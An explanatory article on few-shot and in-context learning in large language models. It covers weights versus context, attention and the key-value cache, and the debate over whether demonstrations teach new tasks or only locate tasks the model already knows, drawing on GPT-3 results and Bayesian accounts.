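# Few-shot learning in large language models: do examples in the prompt act as a temporary memory?

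## What a language model holds in its weights and what it holds in its context

Few-shot learning in large language models means getting a model to do a task by putting a few worked examples of it in the prompt, the text that a user supplies. For example, a user can type three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, and the model will usually translate it without being retrained. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made the method famous, and researchers have disagreed ever since about why it works. The model may learn the task from the examples and store what it learned temporarily, or the examples may only help it find a task it had already picked up in training. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know something about the two places where a language model keeps information,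 its weights and its context.

### Tokens, weights and training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most English tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. In the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein. To write, the model picks a probable token, adds it to the end of the text, and predicts again from the longer text. It answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the likely next token is "Charles", and after that "Darwin".

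The probabilities come from a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic on lists of numbers. The fixed numbers in that arithmetic are the network's weights, or parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training sets their values. Most of the training is pretraining, in which a program has the network predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Because predicting text well requires knowledge, a network that reliably completes "The square root of 4 is" has learned some arithmetic, and one that has seen enough bilingual text will have learned a good deal of French vocabulary.

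Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Before GPT-3, this was the usual way to get a model to do a particular task well, and it typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. Chat assistants go through a broader version called instruction tuning, which uses many kinds of instructions paired with suitable responses. Pretraining and fine-tuning both change the weights, and those changes remain in place for every later user and conversation.

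The context is the text that the model has received or written so far in one session. Its maximum length is the context window. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, enough for about 10 to 100 worked examples. Leading models in 2026 accept a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Claude's developer, Anthropic. The model's weights do not change when it reads the context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes language models as memory-less functions, which retain nothing between calls. A chat seems continuous because the application resends the whole conversation at every turn.

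A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues classified prompts as zero-shot if they contain no demonstrations, one-shot if they contain one, and few-shot if they contain several. In-context learning is any improvement that comes from material in the context while the weights stay unchanged. The term came into use before researchers had agreed on whether "learning" is the right word.

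### Attention and the key-value cache

If the weights stay fixed, the demonstrations can affect the output only through the intermediate results the network computes from them. Almost all large language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revise it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's vector with information from the vectors of earlier tokens.

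Shen (2026), in the MIT lecture course *Intro to Machine Learning*, introduces attention using a small dictionary in a computer program, which pairs apple with pomme, banana with banane and lemon with citron. An ordinary look-up of "orange" fails because the dictionary has no entry for it. Attention instead performs a "soft" look-up, which compares "orange" with every entry and returns a blend of all the stored contents, giving the closest matches the most weight.

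In the network, three weight matrices turn a token's current vector $h_t$ into a query $q_t = W_Q h_t$, a key $k_t = W_K h_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V h_t$. The query encodes what sort of earlier material is relevant at this position, the key is what other positions' queries match against, and the value is the content that a match passes on. The output at position $t$ is a weighted average of the values up to that point:

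$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the coefficients $\alpha_{tj}$ are positive and add up to one. A layer has many attention heads, which run such look-ups in parallel, each with its own matrices. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each.

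The matrices are weights, so they are the same for every token of every prompt, while the keys and values depend on the text. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that the sum for the current token uses only that token's query but needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Software that runs a model therefore discards old queries and stores old keys and values, usually in the graphics processor's memory. This store is called the key-value cache.

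### One prompt, followed through the network

Shen's three pairs also make a good few-shot prompt. The query below is "cherry" because "orange" is the same word in French and would test very little.

> apple → pomme
> banana → banane
> lemon → citron
> cherry →

The software splits this text into tokens and replaces each with a starting vector. The model then processes all the tokens in parallel during the prefill phase, which is a single forward pass (one run of the computation from input to prediction). At every layer, each head computes and stores a key and a value for each token. A model with GPT-3's dimensions stores 9,216 key-value pairs per token, which is why long prompts take up so much memory.

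The stored vectors can hold more than the words. At the first layer, the key and value for "pomme" depend only on that token and its position. From the second layer on, they depend on a vector computed partly from "apple" and the arrow, so they can carry something closer to "French name of the fruit just mentioned". Vectors on the third line can reflect the pattern that the lines share. The architecture permits all this, but experiments are needed to show what trained models store there. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing stored for "apple" can depend on "citron".

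The model predicts the next token from the last arrow in the prompt. At each layer, the arrow's queries are matched against the keys of the whole prompt to bring in a mixture of values, and after the final layer the network converts the resulting vector into probabilities for the next token. A competent model gives the highest probability to "cerise" or its first fragment. That word isn't in the prompt, and the demonstrations for apple, banana and lemon don't contain the French for cherry, so this information had to come from the weights. The demonstrations can show what kind of answer is wanted, in this case a French translation rather than a Spanish one, a colour or a recipe.

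In the decode phase that follows, the model adds each token it generates to the context. It then processes only that new token, adding one key and value per head to the cache and reading the earlier keys and values from it.

When the session ends, the software can discard the cache, and the weights are unchanged. Jurafsky and Martin conclude that whatever the model learned from the prompt is lost and that the model has to learn it again in the next conversation. Engineers can avoid this without changing the weights by saving the cache and loading it again later. According to *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory in language models by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), a cache becomes something like long-term memory only when it is saved and reloaded. An assistant can also write notes to a file during one conversation, and the application can insert them into the model's context at the start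 of the next.

The cache saves computation, but the software could rebuild it from the text and the weights at any point in a session. The information from the demonstrations therefore exists both as text and as vectors computed from that text, and it lasts as long as either remains.

### How far the comparison with human working memory goes

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* calls the context window a "working memory", as distinct from the data the model trained on. This comparison is common, and it seems to fit the usual picture of human memory neatly. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) describes that picture: long-term memory lies in the strengths of the connections between neurons, which would correspond to a model's weights, and working memory lies in the neurons' current activity, which would correspond to its activations.

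They line up less well on capacity. Psychologists commonly put human working memory at about four chunks, where a chunk may be a digit or a whole familiar idea. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave classic memory tests to 50 people and nine models. The people could repeat 6.88 digits on average. Every model was perfect up to 20, the longest span reported. This is hardly surprising, since the cache keeps a record for every token and the exact text remains available for rereading. The people had to answer with the digits out of sight, so the fairer human comparison would be someone with the page still on the desk. (Even the record for every token has exceptions. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that compress the cache to save space, and these no longer keep an exact entry for each one.)

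A second difference is control. In cognitive science, working memory includes actively selecting and updating what it holds, whereas *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes the standard context window as a passive, read-only buffer. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested models with prompts that listed between 3 and 400 successive values for each of 46 categories and asked for the latest value in each. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values. At 400 updates, nearly all the medium-sized models scored zero, while the largest still did fairly well. Instructions to ignore the old values barely helped. In people, this kind of interference tends to level off, apparently because they can detach an outdated item from its cue. The scores probably understate current systems, since the models date from mid-2025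 or before and size helped a great deal, but the results still show that a model can fail to use a correct answer that appears word for word in its context.

People can also keep something in mind without writing it down. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They then asked about each number in 200 separate trials ("Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on). If a model had settled on a number, its rates of "yes" across the ten questions should add up to one. Seven models answered "no" every time, for a total of zero. Even a total near one would not prove much, since one version of GPT-4o reached 1.085 largely by favouring seven, which people also tend to pick. The failure is understandable because a transformer makes a random choice only when it picks a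 token, and the model had not yet produced a token naming its number. Huang and colleagues add that many earlier tests of "working memory" in models left the items in the context, so they tested looking back at the items more than holding them in mind.

### Two questions about the demonstrations

Arguments about few-shot learning often run together a question about memory and a question about learning. The memory question is whether demonstrations act as a temporary memory, and it breaks down into four checks:

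1. Does the system hold information from the demonstrations after processing them?
2. Does that information affect the answer?
3. How long does it last?
4. Does removing the demonstrations remove the effect?

Han and colleagues ask similar questions about all kinds of memory systems, such as whether a memory is "merely recalled" or improves later behaviour. Wang and Sun's results show why we need to check separately whether a model holds information and whether it uses it. The fourth check distinguishes temporary memory from a change in the weights, because a fine-tuned model behaves the same after a company deletes the fine-tuning data.

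The learning question is whether the model forms a new rule (task learning) or picks out one it already had (task recognition). Brown and colleagues saw this ambiguity at the start and said in a footnote that their terms were meant to be neutral about whether a model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from training.

A system can do very well on memory and still learn nothing in this sense. In *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) had GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3, process a short story in which a character writes down a list of arbitrary nouns and later reads the list again. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each noun, which is lower for better-predicted words. With ten nouns, surprisal on the second reading was 2% of its level on the first. It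 was 58% when the second list had the same nouns in a different order, and 96% when the nouns were entirely new. So GPT-2 held both the nouns and their order, and used them to predict the second list. The effect lasted across 435 tokens of intervening story with little loss, so GPT-2 passes all four checks. But a list of arbitrary nouns has no rule to learn, and the ability to repeat a list came from training, since a transformer of the same design with random weights showed no drop in surprisal.

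The fruit prompt is a less obvious case because it does contain a rule. The network stores the three pairs and uses them; without them, "cherry →" could continue in many ways. The pairs therefore serve as memory. But a model trained on a large part of the web did not learn English-to-French translation from three word pairs. It most likely recognised a task it could already do.

A model may also learn a new rule without any temporary memory of examples, for instance when it is fine-tuned on thousands of messages in an invented code and then given a prompt with no demonstrations. A few-shot prompt that teaches such a code is harder to classify. If the model then decodes a new message, someone who believes in task learning will say it has learned a new rule. A sceptic can reply that the code resembles something in the trillions of tokens of training text, or that it combines two or three operations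 the model already had. Much of the disagreement is about how unfamiliar a task must be to rule out that reply.

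## Before and at GPT-3: few-shot learning appears without training on the task (to 2020)

Language models adapted to the text in front of them long before anyone gave them worked examples. In 1990 Roland Kuhn and Renato De Mori proposed the cache language model for speech recognition. The usual models of the time, called n-gram models, predicted each word from the few words before it, using counts from a training corpus. A person dictating a letter about elephants would see such a program mishear "elephant" every time, because the word is rare in English as a whole. A cache model also keeps track of the words used so far in the document. In the simplest version it mixes two estimates:

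$$P(w) = \lambda\, P_{\text{n-gram}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\, P_{\text{cache}}(w)$$

Here $P_{\text{cache}}(w)$ is the word's share of the recent text, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Once the user has corrected the first "elephant", the program is more likely to get the next one right. IBM's speech group tried a form of this method and cut word errors by 24% after the first few hundred words of a document.

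A cache model has a temporary memory by all four checks set out earlier. It stores recent words, which change its predictions for as long as they remain stored, and clearing them removes the effect. But a stored word only raises the probability of that same word. Given the fruit prompt, the model would make "pomme" and "banane" more likely, but not "cerise".

### Networks trained to learn within a sequence

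Researchers in meta-learning trained a network on many small learning problems so that it would get better at using what it had just seen to handle new problems of the same kind. Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues did this in 2001 with LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues, 2016) reports that LSTMs trained this way could learn a quadratic function they had never seen from a few data points.

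Santoro and colleagues gave a network an external memory, a table of vectors that it could write to and read from. It read with a soft look-up much like the attention in today's transformers. They tested it on Omniglot, a collection of over 1,600 handwritten characters with only a few drawings of each. In each episode, they assigned arbitrary labels to five characters and showed the network 50 drawings of them, one by one. The network had to label each drawing and received the correct label only with the next one. The labels changed from episode to episode, so the network could not learn a fixed label for each character in its weights.

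After 100,000 training episodes, Santoro and colleagues stopped all weight changes and tested the network on characters it had never seen. It labeled 82.8% of characters correctly on their second appearance and 98.1% on their tenth. On first appearances it scored 36.4%, against 20% for guessing, apparently because it avoided labels that already belonged to other characters. An LSTM reached only 62.5% by the tenth appearance, and a network without memory stayed near 20%. People who did the task without notes scored 57.3% on the second appearance and 92.4% on the tenth. When the researchers did not wipe the memory between five-character episodes, labels from earlier episodes interfered and training was much slower.

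This case is unusually clear because the pairing of character and label is new each time, so the network must be holding it in temporary memory. The network had already practised the procedure for using the pairing (store a drawing with its label, then look for a resemblance) 100,000 times, because Santoro and colleagues had built the training around that skill. Surprisingly, language models showed something similar even though nobody had arranged such training episodes for them.

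### GPT-2: describing the task in text

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They trained it to predict the text of about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They reasoned that a general system has to model $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, the probability of an output given the input and the task. Language can express all three, so the task can be part of the text. Web pages already contain such sequences, for example when a writer quotes a French remark and then translates it. A model that predicts those pages well enough should therefore learn some translation.

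To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read", and people online write it before a summary. The output scored 21.4 on a standard measure of overlap with human summaries, compared with 15.0 without the cue. So a few characters did get the model to summarise, but poorly, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.

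To test translation, Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 example pairs in the prompt, each with an English sentence, an equals sign and a French sentence. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU into French and 11.5 into English, where BLEU is a 0-to-100 score for overlap with human translations. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5 into English. GPT-2's scores were low, but its training text contained only about 10 megabytes of French, left over after a filter meant to remove non-English text. Radford and colleagues also put example pairs in the prompt for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly.

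They called all of this "zero-shot", even when the prompt contained examples, because the weights did not change. They also described the examples as a way to help the model infer which task they wanted, a task-recognition account that predates any dispute. OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), called the model's translation and question answering "rudimentary".

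### GPT-3: varying the number of demonstrations

Brown and colleagues enlarged the design more than a hundredfold and measured the effect of varying the number of demonstrations. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens and with the same context window. They tested the models zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot on more than two dozen datasets, normally drawing the demonstrations at random from each dataset's training questions.

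On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the largest model scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Google's T5-11B, fine-tuned to answer questions from its weights alone, had reached 60.5% at best. The demonstrations were other quiz questions, so they generally could not supply the missing facts. Most of the seven-point gain probably came from showing the model what an answer should look like, which matters because the scorer compares the model's text with a reference answer. On WebQuestions the gain was much larger, from 14.4% to 41.5%, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the style of the dataset's questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model.

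GPT-3 scored 19.9 BLEU on Romanian-to-English translation with an instruction alone, 38.6 with one example, and 39.5 with 64. As with the fruit prompt, the knowledge was already in the weights, but here the instruction alone did not bring most of it out.

Several demonstrations helped GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2's wrong answers had mostly been reasonable ways to continue the sentence without ending it. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, so that the demonstrations would show that the answer should be one word. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations and 86.4% with several. With one it scored only 72.5%, perhaps because a single example is not enough for the model to recognise the pattern. The smallest model lost almost 20 points in the few-shot format. Demonstrations made little difference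 on the harder of two sets of school science questions, where GPT-3 scored 51.4% with none, 53.2% with one and 51.5% with several.

### Tasks invented for the test

The web contains tasks that closely resemble each of these. To test the model on tasks less like its training data, Brown and colleagues made up their own, including five in which the model had to recover a common English word from a distorted version. Each few-shot prompt contained 100 demonstrations.

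| Distortion | Example | No demonstrations | One | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters inserted | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n | 8.26% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| All but first and last two letters scrambled | opoepnnt | 8.91% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Letters cycled | lyinevitab | 3.66% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| All but first and last letter scrambled | criroptuon | 2.28% | 8.62% | 15.1% |
| Letters reversed | stcejbo | 0.09% | 0.48% | 0.44% |

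Brown and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-3 learns such tasks at test time, because it could rarely do them without demonstrations. They also thought tasks this artificial were unlikely to be in its training data, though they could not be certain.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because a model that has the skill but fails to identify the task from the request would also score low without demonstrations. We know this happened with the Romanian result. The web also has plenty of anagram puzzles, typing errors and words broken up with punctuation. And GPT-3 had already learned the English words used as answers, so the demonstrations only had to show that the answer was the word hidden in the characters.

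The bottom row of the table is evidence that GPT-3 could not freely form simple rules from examples. With 100 examples of reversing words in the prompt, the model got fewer than one word in 200 right. Tokens are part of the reason, since GPT-3 must know how each token is spelled to reverse a word. But the other four tasks also require this, and three of them require a search for a word that fits as well. The demonstrations seem to have helped only where the weights already supported something close to the required operation.

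Arithmetic was the other main test. With demonstrations, GPT-3 solved all 2,000 two-digit addition problems, 80.2% of the three-digit ones, about 25% of the four-digit ones and 9 to 10% of the five-digit ones. To check whether it had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also found that the model often failed to carry a 1, which suggests that it was trying to calculate the answers.

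A search for two written forms would miss sums set out in columns or tables. Even a perfect search would rule out only stored answers. GPT-3 could have learned a method of adding during pretraining and applied it to numbers it had never seen together, which would still be task recognition. The full model with no demonstrations did much better at arithmetic than any of the smaller models did with them, so a good part of the skill must have been in its weights. The demonstrations still helped a great deal, raising the score on four-digit addition from 4.0% with none to 14.0% with one and 25.5% with several. Brown and colleagues wrote that adaptation to the task, "or at the very least recognition of the task", seemed important.

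"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked for a sentence using each. When told that a Gigamuru is a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about getting one from an uncle and loving to play it at home. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, it produced the past tense "screeghed". There were only five completions, and nobody scored them. The meaning of "Gigamuru" could only have come from the prompt, so this is good evidence of temporary memory, but it is poor evidence that GPT-3 learned a new rule, because ordinary English text often introduces a term and then uses it.

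### Clear demonstrations that did not help

GPT-3 did poorly on two tests. In Word in Context (WiC), a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing, and Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings without success. In ANLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Even with demonstrations, every smaller model scored about 33%, the level of guessing, but on the third of the test's three rounds the full model scored almost halfway between guessing and the best fine-tuned system.

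People could easily identify both tasks from a few examples, so unclear demonstrations are an unlikely cause. Brown and colleagues suspected the architecture, because reading only from left to right might make GPT-3 bad at comparing two passages. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions.

### Where Brown and colleagues placed the ability

The footnote in which Brown and colleagues kept their terms neutral between learning and recognition was not their last word on the matter. In the section on limitations they described a spectrum with four points:

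- The training data contains demonstrations just like those in the test.
- The model recognises a task it knows in a different format.
- It adapts to a particular style of a general task, such as question answering.
- It learns a skill entirely from scratch.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggested that how much GPT-3 learns a task from scratch in the prompt, rather than recognizing it from training, might vary from task to task. It said that translation must come from pretraining, while unscrambling words and using invented ones seemed "especially likely" to be learned from scratch. The paper added that it isn't clear which skills people learn from scratch either.

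The spectrum fits their results better than a single answer would, though the case for putting unscrambling at the far end is weak for the reasons above. It is hard to tell where a task belongs on the spectrum. One way is to check what was in the training data, but even OpenAI had trouble doing this. A bug left some of the test questions in GPT-3's training text, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues therefore rescored the model on questions with no detected overlap and found little change on most datasets. This suggests that leaked answers had little effect on most scores, but it doesn't show how often the model had seen other examples of the same task. The other way is to change the demonstrations and see how the model responds, as researchers did in 2022 when they gave the examples random labels.

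### Does the ability appear suddenly in larger models?

A jump in few-shot performance at a certain size might mean that large models do something with demonstrations that small ones cannot do at all. The GPT-3 results were mixed. Scores on TriviaQA and translation rose smoothly across the eight model sizes. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, scores without demonstrations rose steadily and few-shot scores rose faster. In arithmetic, however, the 13-billion-parameter model got about half the two-digit additions and subtractions right and under 10% of the other arithmetic problems, far below the full 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI trained no model between those two sizes, so the change could have been gradual within that gap.

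Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that no one could have predicted it by extending the curve for small models. In their few-shot cases, performance stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs well above it. On a mixed arithmetic test, the climb began at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. On Word in Context, Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters. PaLM reads from left to right, as GPT-3 does, so beating chance on this test did not require the change of architecture that Brown and colleagues had proposed.

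In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose that a model's average loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows. Then its probability of getting a single token right rises smoothly too:

$$p(N) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\tfrac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0$$

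If an answer has $L$ tokens and counts only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly $p(N)^L$, where $p(N)$ is the chance of getting each token right. With five tokens, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise in accuracy. The number of wrong tokens, about $L(1-p(N))$, falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, but its curves resemble the published ones.

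Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability with model size depend on how answers are scored. They gave four GPT-3 models of different sizes two demonstrations per prompt and had them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped with size, but performance improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. With a larger set of test problems, even the small models did slightly better than guessing. Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at claimed cases of such jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% appeared under two ways of scoring. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives full credit if the correct option is the model's top choice and none otherwise.

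Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer was improving in small models while the usual scores stayed flat. They doubted that this was the full explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues countered that multiple-choice scoring has its own threshold, since a model gets no credit for giving the correct option more probability until that option becomes the most likely. When they rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, its jumps disappeared.

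*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a good objection to that last step. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75, although neither model has learned anything about which answer goes with which question. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore reflect better hedging and be weak evidence of mastery of the task. The paper also finds that some abilities appear only once a model's pretraining loss drops below a certain level, even with continuous scoring.

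The metric explanation is convincing for GPT-3's arithmetic, but it does not cover everything. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported abilities appeared to be mirages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reaches a similar view and adds that researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in internal representations within single training runs.

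These graphs also mostly show the score on a task with a fixed number of demonstrations, so a steep rise in few-shot arithmetic may only mean that larger models are better at arithmetic. Lu and colleagues (2024), quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, model memory and linguistic knowledge. This makes it more important to measure separately how models use demonstrations.

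A natural way to measure how much a model learns from demonstrations is to compare its scores with and without them. Brown and colleagues found that this gap often grew with model size, and suggested that larger models might be better at learning from context. But all-or-nothing scoring can distort the gap, just as it distorts the accuracies themselves. Suppose demonstrations add 0.1 to the probability of each token in a five-token answer, for both a small model and a large one. If the small model goes from 0.5 to 0.6, its accuracy rises by 5 points, from 3% to 8%. If the large model goes from 0.8 to 0.9, its accuracy rises by 26 points, from 33% to 59%. The large model then appears to learn far more from the demonstrations, even though they helped both models equally on each token. The results on LAMBADA are harder to explain this way, because the few-shot format made the smallest model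 worse and the largest one better, and all-or-nothing scoring cannot turn a gain into a loss.

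## Examples as pointers to known tasks: the retrieval account (2021–2022)

How much demonstrations add to a score depends partly on how clearly the prompt specifies the task without them. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that OpenAI's prompts had specified tasks poorly. They tested French-to-English translation on two smaller versions of GPT-3. In OpenAI's format, the larger of the two scored 18.7 BLEU with no demonstrations and 27.9 with ten. In a plainer format, with "French:" before the French sentence and "English:" after it, the same model scored 33.3 with no demonstrations and 33.4 with ten.

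From this, Reynolds and McDonell concluded that demonstrations mainly serve for "task location", or directing the model to a task it learned in pretraining. Demonstrations can also misdirect the model. A single demonstration in the plain format lowered the score to 27.6, because the model tended to continue the example's content as if it were the start of a story.

This test covered one language pair, and nobody disputed that the knowledge of French came from the weights. OpenAI had also reported a score of 38.3 for its 13-billion-parameter model with 64 demonstrations, higher than any score Reynolds and McDonell got, and they couldn't repeat that test because of limits on OpenAI's service. Even where a good instruction can replace the demonstrations, the demonstrations may still do more than the instruction does.

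### Predicting by averaging over tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) expressed the idea mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They started from the fact that documents are internally consistent. A short biography typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that infers early that it is reading a biography will predict the rest better. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that shapes a document its concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model can use the same skill to infer that the lines share a concept, and continue with "Polish".

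If the possible concepts, or tasks, form a list, the model's prediction is an average over them:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer and $\theta$ is a task. The last factor, the posterior, is the probability of the task given the prompt. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to $p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$, where the prior $p(\theta)$ reflects how common the task was in the training text.

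Two tasks that are easy to confuse show how this works. The example comes from Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. A list of countries and cities might give each country's capital or its largest city. The line "Japan → Tokyo" fits both, but "Australia → Sydney" fits only the largest city, unless the writer has made a common mistake. Suppose that the capital task has a prior of 0.9 and the largest-city task 0.1, and that each demonstration like the Sydney one is four times likelier under the largest-city task. After $n$ of them, the odds in favour of that task are

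$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 4^n$$

| Demonstrations | Odds for "largest city" | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 7.11 | 0.88 |

If the prompt ends with "USA →" and each task gives its own answer with certainty, the last column is also the probability of "New York". The most probable answer changes from Washington to New York at the second demonstration. Both rules were available from the start, even though the change looks like a learning curve. So a score that rises with the number of demonstrations is not in itself evidence that the model has learned a new rule.

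"Japan → Tokyo" would not change the odds, since it is equally likely under both tasks. Tong and colleagues tested how much such ambiguity matters by asking two Qwen3 models to name a sport for each country. The models got 16% and 20% right with eight demonstrations that fitted several rules, and 56% and 60% right with eight that pointed to a distinctive national sport. The retrieval account predicts this improvement, but clearer examples would also help a model that learned the task from the prompt.

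### What Xie and colleagues proved

A few-shot prompt strings together examples that would not normally follow one another in a document. No biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a model trained only on biographies should assign the prompt a low probability under every concept it has learned. The main result of Xie and colleagues is that the model can still infer the right concept.

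They modelled each document as the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states at random and emits a token at each one. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves. The proof assumes, among other things, that:

- the language model has learned the training distribution exactly,
- the task in the prompt is one of the concepts in that distribution,
- the separator between examples, such as a line break, doesn't strongly favour any concept,
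- the correct concept gives the prompt a probability above zero.

Call the correct concept $\theta^*$. For any rival $\theta$, define the average evidence per example:

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

The prompt multiplies the rival's prior, relative to that of $\theta^*$, by $e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}$. In the cities example, $r_n$ for the capital task is $-\log 4$, so each demonstration divides that task's relative weight by four. Xie and colleagues showed that $r_n$ stays negative if the tokens inside each example provide more information about the concept than is lost through the unnatural transitions between examples. Every rival's relative weight then shrinks exponentially, and with enough examples the model's top answer becomes the best possible one. When some rivals are too similar to rule out, the remaining error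 still shrinks as the examples get longer, under some further conditions. The input tokens, as well as the answers, are therefore evidence about the task.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built GINC, an artificial training set of 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. They trained small transformers and LSTMs on it, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In one setting, accuracy was 60% for a 4-layer transformer, 81% for a 12-layer one and 85% for a 16-layer one, although the 12- and 16-layer models predicted ordinary GINC text equally well. An LSTM reached 96%, so the ability doesn't require attention.

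In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept and when it contained every possible transition between tokens at random. It also failed when Xie and colleagues trained a network on five concepts but took the prompts from five new ones. That last test is almost impossible to run on GPT-3 because nobody can list the tasks in its training text.

The failure does not show that large models would fail in the same way. A network trained on only five concepts can do well by telling those five apart, and gains little from learning a more general procedure. Santoro and colleagues' network was given a new assignment of labels in every episode and learned to label characters that were not in its training data, so the variety of tasks in training evidently matters.

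### A task with a prior of zero

The Bayesian account can handle rare tasks. If the largest-city task had a prior of only 0.001, five demonstrations would raise its posterior probability to just above one half. But a task with a prior of zero would stay at zero even after a thousand perfect demonstrations, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence. The model could only mix the predictions of tasks it already had. Xie and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that the prompt's task belongs to the training distribution.

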